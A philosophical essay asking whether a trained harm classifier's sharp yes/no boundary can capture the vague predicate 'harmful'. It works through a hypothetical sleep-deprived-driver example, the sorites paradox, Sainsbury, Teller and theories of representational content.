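# Whether learned classifiers can express precise extensions of vague predicates such as "harmful"

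## Vague predicates and trained classifiers

A vague predicate, such as "tall", "bald" or "harmful", clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, but has borderline cases where neither answer seems right. A trained classifier is a computer program that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how platforms rely on language models for content moderation, using them to label text with disputed terms such as "hate speech" and "incitement". A classifier for harm returns yes or no for every text, including those over which careful people would hesitate. It therefore has a sharp boundary, although the word "harmful" seems to have none.

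### Predicates, extensions and borderline cases

A predicate is an expression, such as "is French", "drinks" or "is harmful", that applies or fails to apply to things. Its extension is the set of things to which it applies. Two predicates can share an extension and still differ in meaning. The standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999), is "has a heart" and "has kidneys". Philosophers suppose that every creature with one has the other, but the two phrases express different properties, because a property fixes an extension in every possible circumstance and not only in the actual one. Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, formally defines a property as a function from possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) to extensions. The two functions differ if some possible world contains an animal with a heart and no kidneys, even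 if ours does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. In a borderline case, the predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when we know the relevant facts. For example, a man 1.8 metres in height is a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall.

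The discussion from here on relies mainly on one invented example. A driver writes that she has been awake for *n* hours and asks whether she should drive home. The reply is "It is fine to drive home." One hundred raters, people whose job is to label text, read the exchange and mark the reply as harmful or not harmful. Only *n* changes from case to case; the driver, car, road and distance stay the same. The rater share, the proportion of raters who choose "harmful", rises with *n*.

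| Hours awake | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who call the reply harmful | 12% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 88% | 97% |

This survey is hypothetical, and its numbers don't measure the real dangers of driving tired, but the pattern should be familiar. The reply is clearly harmful when the driver has been awake for 24 hours and harmless when the driver got up an hour ago. At 19 hours the raters split evenly, and some of them would probably keep disagreeing even if they saw the crash statistics.

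### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox arises because vague predicates lack an evident boundary. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap", and historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* starts from the truth that one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not; if two do not, then three do not. After 999,999 such steps, the conclusion is that a million grains do not make a heap.

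Such an argument needs cases in an order, along a dimension that decides whether the predicate applies. It needs neighbours that differ slightly or not noticeably at all. And it needs a predicate that is true of the first case and false of the last. Hours awake will serve, with the minute as the unit and "not harmful" as the predicate:

1. After 60 minutes awake, it is not harmful to tell the driver that it is fine to drive home.
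2. For any number *m*, if it is not harmful to tell her so after *m* minutes awake, it is not harmful after *m* + 1 minutes.
3. Therefore, it is not harmful to tell her so after 1,440 minutes awake, which is 24 hours.

Getting from 60 minutes to 1,440 takes 1,380 uses of the second premise, each an ordinary inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The first premise is true and the logic appears valid, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse. If we start from the harmful reply at 24 hours and subtract one minute at a time, we conclude that it is harmful to tell someone who got up an hour ago that she may drive.

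The second premise is suspect. It is appealing because "harmful" seems to have what the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance, in that a minute seems too small a change to turn a harmless reply into a harmful one. But the logician George Boolos observed that premises of this form entail preposterous conditionals by themselves. In the driver's case, the premise entails that if the reply is harmless after one hour awake, it is harmless after 24. Nobody would accept that conditional if it were presented without the intermediate steps.

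Suppose the reply is harmless at 60 minutes and harmful at 1,440. If we reject the premise that a harmless reply always remains harmless after one more minute, classical logic implies that there is a number *m* such that the reply is harmless at *m* minutes and harmful at *m* + 1. This is the line-drawing form of the paradox. It proves that there is a last harmless minute but does not identify which minute that is. Some philosophers accept that there is such an unknown minute, and others change the theory of truth or the logic to avoid this conclusion.

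The forced march is a more practical version of the sorites paradox. A competent speaker goes through the series one case at a time and must give a verdict on each. Either she changes her verdict between two cases with no difference she can defend, or she keeps giving the same verdict until it becomes absurd. Outside the exercise she can shrug, hedge or change the subject, but a classifier with two outputs must always give one of them. But drawing a sharp line does not by itself show a misunderstanding of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness reports Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

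### Ambiguity, generality and ignorance

People call a remark "vague" for several reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with the sorites paradox.

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young human being, and a speaker can say which she meant while still speaking literal English. She cannot resolve vagueness the same way. She cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" by intending it, because the word does not have that meaning, and people would take her to be stipulating it for some special purpose. Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in whether learning of them gives a speaker reason to back off from a claim. Someone who calls a reply harmful has no reason to take it back on learning that "harmful" has a second sense, but she ought to back off if she learns that the reply is a borderline case of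 the sense she had in mind.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which one word has many precise readings that lie close together. "Tall", for example, could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. Such precise readings, called precisifications, play a large part in some theories of vagueness. But speakers' freedom to choose among a word's existing meanings is a good reason to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. A company can settle by announcement that its classifier deals with physical harm. If it announces that "harmful" means "given to a driver awake for 19 hours or more", it has introduced a new use of the word and left the question about the old use unanswered.

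Generality is breadth of coverage. "Harmful" covers poisons, slanders and bad medical advice, but that breadth does not make it vague. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many things and has no borderline cases.

Ordinary ignorance is harder to separate out. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" only because nobody can tell by looking. His mother can work out his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. The Stanford entry calls such cases relative, because they are borderline relative to one means of finding out. A case is absolute if no possible inquiry could settle it. Some of the split at 18 or 19 hours surely comes from relative cases. Raters may not know how fast reactions slow down after a night without sleep, and some would change their labels if they learned it. If raters knew every relevant fact, including the exact probability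 and severity of a crash and the driver's whole medical history, and it was still an open question whether the reply was harmful, the case would be absolute.

It is also unclear where the borderline cases start. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can name the minute at which it begins, or the minute at which the reply to the driver stops being clearly harmless. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Sorting replies into "harmful", "borderline" and "harmless" doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces one unexplained boundary with two. A few philosophers, including Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion.

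### The predicate "harmful"

"Harmful" has nearly all of these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it as their example of a word that is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things, and even when we specify emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies. In the driver's case, physical harm is the obvious reading, but there are still borderline cases.

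"Harmful" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for what does harm and for what is liable to do harm. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, propose that for an event to harm someone is for it to adversely affect her well-being. Suppose the driver sets off after 22 hours awake and arrives safely. On their analysis, the reply may well have harmed nobody. Yet the 88 of 100 raters who call it harmful are not mistaken, because they read the exchange without knowing how the journey ended and could judge only whether the reply was liable to do harm. Liability comes in degrees, which is how the problem with *n* arises.

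Philosophers dispute how to analyse harm. On one leading account, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. Johansson and Risberg, who defend a different account, object with the case of a villain who sprays tear gas in one of his victim's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The victim would have been worse off without the act, so the leading account implies that the act did not harm the victim, which is hard to believe. Johansson and Risberg also count it in favour of their own account that it leaves unclear cases of harm unclear. A correct definition of "harmful" therefore need not supply a boundary. If "adversely affects" and "well-being" are vague, a definition that uses them is vague too.

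If harm is an adverse effect on well-being, then calling a reply harmful partly evaluates it. Philosophers call concepts that both evaluate and describe "thick", a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" and "murder" as examples and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong". "Harmful" seems to be thick. Two raters can agree exactly on the probability of a crash, which is a description, and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as harmful.

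Whether a vague predicate applies can also depend on several underlying dimensions. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden 2023) calls such adjectives multidimensional and gives the example of "healthy", which depends on the heart, the muscles and bones, freedom from disease and so on. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, list welfare as a multidimensional concept, and if welfare is one, harm to welfare should be one too. Suppose one driver has been awake for 20 hours and lives five minutes away, while another has been awake for 18 and faces three hours of motorway. Which of them it is more harmful to send home depends on how we weigh tiredness against distance. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that for many adjectives more than one way of combining the dimensions is admissible, so even the comparative is often vague. The running example keeps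 everything but *n* fixed, so it is far simpler than the cases a real classifier has to deal with.

### How engineers train a classifier

A trained classifier gets its category from examples, not from a definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the procedure for pictures of plants, and the same procedure applies to text. Engineers collect inputs and label each one, here as "harmful" or "not harmful". The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For each input it computes a score, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. A loss function, also called a cost function, measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

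A common loss function equals −ln *s* for an example labelled "harmful" and −ln(1 − *s*) for one labelled "not harmful", where *s* is the classifier's score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is "harmful" and about 2.30 if it is "not harmful", so confident errors produce large losses.

What happens when the labels conflict? Take the reply at 18 hours, and suppose that the engineers feed in all 100 labels and not just the majority's. The average loss is −(0.34 ln *s* + 0.66 ln(1 − *s*)). That comes to 0.85 for a score of 0.1 and to 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and it reaches its lowest value, 0.64, at a score of 0.34. The best score is the rater share. A very simple classifier, a logistic regression with hours awake as its only input, can match the whole table:

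*s*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2/3)(*n* − 19)))

In whole percentages, this gives 12%, 34%, 50%, 66%, 88% and 97% at the six points. It also scores cases that no rater saw, such as 52% at 19 hours and 7 minutes.

The curve is smooth. To turn a score into a verdict, engineers set a decision threshold, and the classifier outputs yes for any score at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the cut-off, the point in the series at which the verdict changes, falls at 19 hours. The classifier therefore outputs no for a driver awake for 18 hours and 59 minutes and yes for one awake for 19 hours. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 without changing any parameters moves the cut-off to about 17 hours and 44 minutes. According to the encyclopedia, the choice of threshold depends partly on utility, that is, on how good or bad the results of each verdict would be. The loss above does not measure utility.

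Courts had to give verdicts on borderline cases long before computers did. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson retells an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires a set of identical defendants to be prosecuted "within a reasonable time". Endicott argues that one day more or less makes no difference to whether a delay is reasonable, yet for some pair of defendants in the borderline region, one must be prosecuted and the other let go. Asgeirsson points out that most theorists of vagueness would reject the principle about the single day, but that the example works about as well if it relies on borderline cases instead. Either way the court must rule, and few people would think it had discovered the exact day on which the delay became unreasonable.

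The classifier, too, must change its label somewhere between one hour and 24 hours to get the clear cases right. With a threshold of 0.5, the label changes at 19 hours. Did training find the point where harm begins, did somebody choose that point, or neither?

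## Computing a sharp set and meaning a sharp property

The driver's classifier changes its verdict at 19 hours, and it is tempting to conclude that training discovered when the reply becomes harmful. That conclusion runs together four different claims:

- (Computation) The classifier computes a sharp set, *H*, which contains exactly the inputs that get a yes.
- (Admissibility) *H* is an admissible precisification of "harmful": it makes the word exact while respecting the clear cases and the logical links between cases.
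- (Extension) *H* is the extension of "harmful", the one set of things to which the word applies.
- (Meaning) A yes from the classifier means the property that has *H* as its extension.

Someone who moves straight from computation to meaning probably has something like this argument in mind:

1. The classifier outputs either yes or no for every input, and never both. So there is a sharp set *H* of inputs that get a yes.
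2. Training brought the classifier's verdicts into line with those of competent speakers. So *H* is an admissible precisification of "harmful".
3. The way competent speakers use a word fixes its extension, and the classifier has learned how they use "harmful". So *H* is the extension of "harmful".
4. The output of a detector means the property that it detects. So a yes means the property that has *H* as its extension.

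The inference to a sharp set is valid, but it shows little. A program that outputs yes whenever a message has an even number of characters also computes a sharp set, and that set has nothing to do with harm.

For *H* to be admissible, the classifier must also get every clear case right, and it must never output yes for a shorter time awake and no for a longer one when everything else is equal. The curve from the driver's example meets both conditions, because its score always rises with *n*. A real classifier that reads free text almost certainly fails somewhere, and a single wrong verdict on a clear case makes *H* inadmissible, even if the classifier's error rate is low.

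Even if a classifier makes no clear mistakes, it does not follow that its set is the extension of "harmful". Lowering the threshold of the driver's classifier from 0.5 to 0.3 moves its cut-off earlier. Both versions have the same parameters, learned from the same labels, and both classify one hour and 24 hours correctly. If learning the competent use of "harmful" were enough to make a classifier's set the extension, the word would have two different extensions.

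Even if a classifier has the right extension, we can't infer from that alone which property its "yes" means. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" share an extension but express different properties. The premise about detectors doesn't help until we know which property the classifier detects.

### Two neighbours with different verdicts

The computation claim has a short proof. Take the messages in which the driver reports 60 minutes awake, 61 minutes, and so on up to 1,440. Suppose the verdict depends only on the message, and the classifier outputs no for the first and yes for the last. Then there is an earliest message that gets a yes. It is not the 60-minute message, so the series also contains the message reporting one minute less, which gets a no. These two messages differ by a minute and get different verdicts.

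With a threshold of 0.5, the two messages are those at 1,139 and 1,140 minutes, which score 0.497 and 0.500. Anyone who can query the classifier can find such a pair in at most 11 tries by testing the message halfway between a known no and a known yes, keeping the half whose ends still get different answers, and repeating.

The line-drawing form of the sorites paradox has the same structure, but it concerns harm, and some philosophers avoid its conclusion by changing the logic of "harmful". The outputs of a program don't require a special logic. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, base their whole treatment of the paradox on this difference. They imagine that Aliya looks at formations of sand and must call each one a heap, something other than a heap, both, or neither. Even if "heap" is vague and two of her answers may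 be nonsense, her answer to each formation is not vague as long as she answers consistently. The same would be true of a classifier with a third output, "borderline", except that its output would change at two sharp points instead of one.

Their general result is that three assumptions cannot all hold for anything that responds to inputs, whether a person or a machine. Supervenience means that the same input always gets the same response. Tolerance means that every input has a neighbourhood of close inputs that all get the same response as it does. Connectedness means that a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods joins two inputs whose responses differ. A classifier with fixed parameters satisfies supervenience, and the driver's messages form a connected series if neighbourhoods consist of messages a minute apart, so tolerance must fail.

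Language models often sample their output, so the same message can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. The verdict then no longer depends only on the input, but the probability of a yes still does, so the proof applies to that probability instead. Suppose the driver's classifier outputs yes with a probability equal to its score. That probability is different at 24 hours than at one hour, so it must change during at least one of the minutes in between. On the fitted curve, the largest change in a single minute is about 0.28 percentage points, at around 19 hours.

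It is much easier to believe that one minute slightly raises the probability of a reply being judged harmful than that it turns a harmless reply into a harmful one. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use the analogy of a big rusty balance. Near its tipping point, the balance behaves randomly, and one atom could well raise the probability of its tipping to the right by a very small amount, even though it seems absurd that one atom could tip it.

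Randomness doesn't give us a vague set, though. A classifier of this kind has no set *H* until somebody decides how often an input must get a yes to count. If we count the inputs that get a yes at least half the time, the sharp cut-off at 19 hours comes back. More layers of randomness don't make the set vague either. Suppose a server sends each message to one of two copies of the classifier with equal probability. If one copy outputs yes for a message with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, the message gets a yes with probability 0.6. If the probabilities drift over time, the time of the query becomes part of the input.

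### Lines that a word permits but does not require

*Concepts Without Boundaries* (Sainsbury, 1990) offers a useful comparison for how a classifier's line relates to the word. An art shop has tubes of paint that run by tiny steps from red to yellow, and it puts them on two shelves with those labels. The yellowest tube on the red shelf may look just like the reddest tube on the yellow shelf. The shop has done nothing wrong, since it had to put the tubes somewhere, but nothing in the concept of red required it to divide them there rather than one tube further along.

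Sainsbury's point is that "the concept does not require us to apply the word here" is much weaker than "the concept requires us not to apply the word here". The two are equivalent for *prime number*, because every number either must count as prime or must not, but they are not equivalent for *red*, which leaves us some freedom over the tubes in the middle. The driver's classifier resembles the shop, because competent speakers may draw the cut-off at 19 hours or at 19 hours and one minute. This supports the admissibility claim but not the extension claim.

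*Vague Representation* (Rayo 2005) describes a similar position from the point of view of the person deciding. A game show contestant must send away some of the men in a room, guided only by a photograph of a bald man. The room holds 2,001 men, the first with no hairs, the next with 100, the next with 200, and so on up to 200,000. She can choose sensibly, for example by never keeping a man who is clearly less bald than one she sends away, but exactly where she divides the group is still arbitrary. Rayo thinks that someone helping the police with a line-up would be in the same position with only a dying witness's statement, "the murderer is bald", as a guide. The statement provides considerations to weigh but no rule for sorting the men.

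Rayo gives a reason to doubt the premise that competent use fixes an extension. He considers theories on which "bald" is true of people with at most a certain number of hairs, and asks how well each theory matches how speakers use the word. On his illustrative curves, a limit of 60,000 hairs fits better than a limit of 10,000, so use does rule out some limits. But the difference in fit between a limit of *n* and a limit of *n* + 1 is tiny, and we could reverse it by counting a few more people as members of the community or by measuring fit slightly differently. If no way of measuring fit is uniquely correct, we have no reason to expect a unique best theory.

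Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov go further and hold that such choices cannot be right or wrong. Three people who must agree on a boundary for "close to 1" could settle on 3/4 or equally on 3,001/4,000. They compare supposing that one of these was correct all along to supposing that a newborn already has a correct name, which the parents might miss. They also suspect that the sorites paradox is so persuasive because people notice that they cannot justify any particular boundary and wrongly conclude that nobody can draw one. An engineer can easily draw a boundary by setting a threshold, but doing so does not justify where she put it.

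The analogy with names assumes that epistemicism, the view that vague predicates have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know, is false. An epistemicist would deny that we choose boundaries the way we choose names. So our inability to find the boundary is not enough to reject the extension claim.

### Concepts without boundaries

Sainsbury himself thinks that "red", "child" and almost every other ordinary predicate have no extension. Any object either definitely belongs to a given set or definitely doesn't. But some paints are neither definitely red nor definitely not red, so they would neither definitely belong to a set of red things nor definitely fall outside it. He concludes that there is no set of red things. If he is right, there is no set of harmful replies either, so *H* cannot be that set.

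A third set for the people in between would only add another unexplained boundary. Sainsbury argues that a single heartbeat can't end definite childhood any more than it can end childhood, and that adding more sets wouldn't help, since "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". He invents a predicate, "child\*", which is true of anyone whose heart has made fewer than 1,000,000 beats, false of anyone whose heart has made over 1,000,050, and borderline for everybody else. It has borderline cases but behaves nothing like "child". He concludes that a concept is vague because it lacks boundaries, not merely because it has borderline cases. A classifier with a "borderline" output would have learned something like "child\*".

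To explain how a concept can classify without sets, Sainsbury points to the colour spectrum, in which we see different colours but no lines between them. He suggests thinking of concepts as magnetic poles. Some objects cluster at one pole, some at another, and some are attracted to both without joining either cluster.

This may bring back the sorites paradox. If we deny that the reply is ever harmless at one minute and harmful at the next, we contradict the fact that it is harmless at one hour and harmful at 24. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?*, calls this the No Sharp Boundaries paradox and thinks it shows that we need a word like "definitely". We can consistently say that the reply is never definitely harmless at one minute and definitely harmful at the next, because borderline minutes can lie in between. Sainsbury's distinction between not requiring and forbidding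 serves a similar purpose, but he has to add that "required" has no boundary either, which he doesn't show. He admits that the logic of his position is unfinished.

An epistemicist can also resist the argument about sets. If "not definitely red" only means "not knowably red", a borderline paint can belong to the set of red things even though we cannot know that it does.

### Teller's argument from finite means

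Teller, in *Predicates Without Extensions*, accepts Sainsbury's conclusion and offers a separate argument for people who are not ready to give up epistemicism:

1. Outside mathematics, picking out one property as opposed to similar candidates requires infinitely precise discrimination.
2. Any natural process that gives a predicate its meaning can make only finite discriminations.
3. So, outside mathematics, no natural process could pick out one unique property as the meaning of a predicate.

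To support the premise about infinite precision, Teller imagines moving the logs in a neat stack of firewood out of place a little at a time. If "heap" expresses an exact property, then at some point moving one log by a micrometre or less turns the stack into a heap. The exact distance at which this happens is a real number, and other properties put the change at other real numbers. Whatever gave "heap" its meaning would have had to separate the right property from uncountably many others. He thinks the same is true of "open" for windows and "full" for glasses.

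He supports the premise about finite means with the example of the metre, which people have defined more carefully than any ordinary word. The metre was once the length of a particular bar, but the bar bent and expanded with heat, and the marks on it had some width. It is now defined as the distance light travels in a certain time, with a relative uncertainty of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Uncountably many lengths still fit within that uncertainty. If metrologists cannot single out one length, speakers who learned "heap" from their parents have not singled out one property.

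I find the premise about finite means hard to deny, but "picking out" a property may not require telling it apart from others. A dart lands in one place even if nobody could have aimed there rather than right beside it. An epistemicist could say that the use of a word similarly settles its meaning. Others suppose that some properties are more natural than their neighbours and so become the meanings of our words without our having to single them out. Teller's argument shows at most that speakers do not select a unique property by telling it apart from the rest.

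Teller replaces properties with open-ended rules. A flowerpot is, roughly, a container for growing plants, but if we keep making the pot shallower, the rule eventually no longer settles what to call it. Competent speakers can then disagree without either being mistaken. Talk of "the property of being a flowerpot" is an idealisation, like a physicist's treatment of water as a continuous fluid, and it works well away from borderline cases. A classifier applies an exact rule even in borderline cases, where Teller thinks the idealisation fails.

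### Messages and situations

A classifier seems to escape this argument. Its inputs are strings of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, which is a finite number. The computer also stores each score with finitely many digits, so dividing the messages into two sets doesn't require infinitely fine distinctions. The program that divides them defines a mathematical function, and Teller exempts mathematics, so *H* is as exact as the set of even numbers below 100.

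But *H* is a set of messages, whereas "harmful" applies to replies that people receive in particular situations. To connect the two, we need an encoding, *e*, which turns a situation *x* into a message. If *C* is the classifier, a situation gets a yes when *C*(*e*(*x*)) is yes, so the result depends on both *e* and *C*. Suppose that drivers report how long they have been awake in whole hours, and the classifier outputs yes from "19 hours" upwards. With the same parameters and threshold, drivers who round down get a yes once they have been awake for 19 hours, those who round to the nearest hour get one from 18 hours and 30 minutes, and those who round up get one as soon as they pass 18 hours.

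One situation can also have many encodings. A driver might write that she has been awake for 19 hours, or that she got up at six yesterday morning and it is now one o'clock. A text classifier may well output yes for one wording and no for the other. If it does, it has sorted the wordings rather than the situation. We could count a situation as harmful if any accurate description of it gets a yes, but "accurate description" is vague. The company could instead make every driver fill in a form with the exact number of minutes since she woke.

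The form helps with wording, but somebody still has to fill it in. Waking up is gradual, and no fact about the driver settles the millisecond at which it happened. Teller makes the same point about height. Atoms, each about 0.00000003 centimetres across, constantly come and go from the top of a person's head, so it makes no sense to call someone 157.83592846 centimetres tall. His argument also applies to the link between situations and messages, because that link is itself a finite natural process.

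The encoding also leaves out relevant facts. Two drivers send identical messages after 17 hours awake, but one has taken a sedative that she doesn't mention. The classifier must give both the same verdict, although the reply may be harmful to one and harmless to the other. So even if "harmful" had no borderline cases, no set of messages could be its extension unless the messages described everything that matters to harm.

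Teller has more trouble with the messages themselves. He considers an objection from Dorothy Edgington about the heights over which competent speakers may faultlessly disagree whether someone is short. Suppose 160 centimetres is such a height and 150 is clearly short. Then there must be a lowest height that permits disagreement, which is again a sharp boundary. Teller answers that heights are not exact enough for the question to make sense. But the driver's series contains 1,381 discrete messages, which we can copy exactly. If classical logic applies to "permits disagreement", there is a first message that permits it. Teller can say that each message stands for many situations, but that seems to explain why speakers disagree about a message without removing the argument for a first one.

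### The argument from misclassification

Even if *H* is an exact set of inputs, it is a further question whether a yes from the classifier means that the input belongs to *H*. The output is a single bit, and *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the familiar point that a string of bits has no content on its own because its meaning depends on an outside decoder. Engineers could swap the two outputs, so that 1 stood for "harmless", without changing which messages the classifier groups together, so something besides the grouping must give the output its meaning.

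A simple proposal is that it means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a view of this kind the crude causal theory. As *Covariance II* explains it, a type of symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. For a classifier, the property that reliably causes a yes is that of belonging to *H*, so this theory would deliver exactly the meaning claim. It would also make error impossible:

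1. A yes means that the input belongs to *H*.
2. *H* contains exactly the inputs that get a yes.
3. So every yes is true.
4. But some of the classifier's yeses are false.

A driver might write that she flew for 24 hours, slept for nine and woke two hours ago. If the classifier outputs yes because of "24 hours", any engineer would record a false positive. Yet the message belongs to *H* because it got a yes, so if a yes means only that a message belongs to *H*, the yes is true. The numbered claims therefore contradict each other. The definition of *H* guarantees the second, so we have to give up either the claim that classifiers make mistakes or the claim that a yes means membership of *H*.

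This argument against the meaning claim doesn't depend on vagueness, because it would work equally well for a classifier of prime numbers. One could consistently reply that "mistake" only means a mismatch with what the engineers wanted, and that the output itself is never wrong, but then a yes does not mean "harmful", and nobody should read it as a verdict on harm.

Sainsbury made a related point in 1990 about neural networks as a model of how people might recognise colours. A strong output from a red-recognising network might explain why someone confidently says "red". It would not explain why anything at least as red as a red thing *ought* to be called "red", rather than merely being likely to be. Similarly, a complete account of what makes a classifier output yes would not settle when it should.

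### The disjunction problem

Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs normally cause an inner symbol, but a blow to the head can also cause it. A causal theory must explain why the symbol means *dog* and not *dog or blow to the head*, which would make it correct in both cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds that the causal path from a dog to a brain state includes many intermediate points, such as the pattern of reflected light, so the theory must also explain why the state represents the dog and not the light. Both problems apply to the driver's classifier. Its yes might mean *harmful*, or *harmful or about a 24-hour flight*, or only that certain tokens occur in the message.

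Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Lancaster University's *Fodor* gives the example of a symbol for a cow that other things sometimes cause. They cause it only because cows do, whereas cows would cause it even if the other things didn't. This handles the 24-hour flight fairly well. The classifier outputs yes for that message because training linked long hours awake with yes, and that link would remain if the flight message no longer produced a yes. Asymmetric dependence is much less help at 19 hours and five minutes. The yes there also depends on the labels for clearer cases, since changing those labels would move the curve, but that dependence doesn't determine whether the yes is correct.

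Another response requires less than a perfect match between symbol and cause. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that error is obviously possible if a belief has a content precisely when the two are positively correlated. A positive correlation allows exceptions. But in the driver's series, a yes correlates positively with being awake for at least 18 hours, for at least 19 and for at least 20. The condition therefore allows for error but also allows many contents, and something else would have to determine which of them the yes has.

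### Function and training

The most influential answer appeals to function. A doorbell's ring means that somebody has pressed the button, even when faulty wiring caused it, because the bell's function is to signal that the button has been pressed. Feser (2010) uses this example to explain the view of Fred Dretske, who thought that biological needs could supply functions that do not come from us. Dretske's standard case is a bacterium with magnetosomes, tiny magnetic organs that steer it towards oxygen-free water, where it thrives. According to lecture notes from the University of Houston, the magnetosomes' orientation varies with several things, including the Earth's magnetic field, the downward direction and the oxygen-free water. Function is supposed to determine that they represent the water, because they help the bacterium by leading it there.

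Ruth Millikan's version separates what a device is for from what it can do. *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device can have a proper function it cannot perform, because something went wrong when it was produced. A classifier can likewise have the function of detecting harm and be bad at it.

Millikan also considers how the signal is used. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her account with vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, because those are the circumstances in which each response would help the monkeys survive. A moderation system that blocks a reply when the classifier outputs yes corresponds to the listening monkey. On this account, the yes is true when blocking would be appropriate. If a second company uses the same classifier to decide when to show a warning,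 its yes is true when a warning would be appropriate. The classifier's outputs therefore mean different things at the two companies, even though both use the same set *H*.

A function acquired through training makes it possible for a classifier's output to be wrong, but it also makes the output's meaning vague. Engineers adjusted the parameters to bring the scores closer to the "harmful" labels. If that history gives the classifier the function of detecting harm, then a yes at 19 hours and five minutes is true if and only if the reply at 19 hours and five minutes is harmful, which is a borderline case. The classifier clearly outputs yes, but whether that yes is true is no clearer than whether the raters' answers are. If "harmful" has a hidden boundary, that boundary determines whether the output is true, and it need not lie at 19 hours.

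A closer look at the classifier's history would probably not yield anything sharper. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to such theories is that they cannot assign determinate functions, and so cannot assign determinate contents. Stephen Stich had the same worry about Dretske's account. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes a persistent tension, in theories that base content on an agent's evolutionary or learning history, between giving states determinate contents and allowing them to misrepresent. The tension arises for the classifier too. If its "yes" means whatever triggered it during training, in every detail, then no "yes" during training was false. If we ignore some of the details so that a few of those answers can be false, more than one content fits the details that remain.

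### Recent work on neural networks

Philosophers developed these theories for animals, and they may not extend to software. The classic test is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man, created accidentally by lightning. If content requires an evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts have no content. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer, that Swampman lacks settled content at first but acquires it as he learns from feedback and his successful responses stabilise. On Shea's view, learning and design can supply functions, so training can too. If a random number generator happened to write a file identical to the driver's classifier, the file would compute *H* from the start, but on Shea's theory it would not yet represent harm. This is another reason to distinguish computing from meaning.

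Landau and Keren mainly criticize the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that large models come to represent things in similar ways because they all approximate one reality. The evidence for it comes from measurements showing that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such measurements record only how activity varies with inputs, which is what gave rise to the disjunction problem. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once the researchers controlled for chance correlations, which grow more numerous as models get bigger. Likewise, if ten classifiers all put the cut-off near 19 hours, they might have learned from similar labels, so their agreement would not show that harm begins there.

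*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how what a state represents depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it. Theories of content combine these two conditions in different ways, and teleological theories tie the information to the evolutionary environment, or possibly the learning environment. Researchers can test use by altering a network's internal activity and observing the output. If they raised an internal number that tracks hours awake in the driver's classifier and the verdict changed from no to yes, that would be good evidence that the number represents hours awake, but not that harm begins at 19 hours.

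Formal work tends to take content as given. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) assumes that some of a model's vectors represent objects, and leaves open what makes them do so. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics, which includes Dretske's and Millikan's theories, can explain which content a state has within a system that already uses content, but not how such a system first arises. This may not matter much for the classifier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that these theories mainly concern original intentionality, which is content that doesn't derive from anyone's interpretation. A classifier, like a doorbell, can get its function from the people who installed it, and they wanted it to detect harm.

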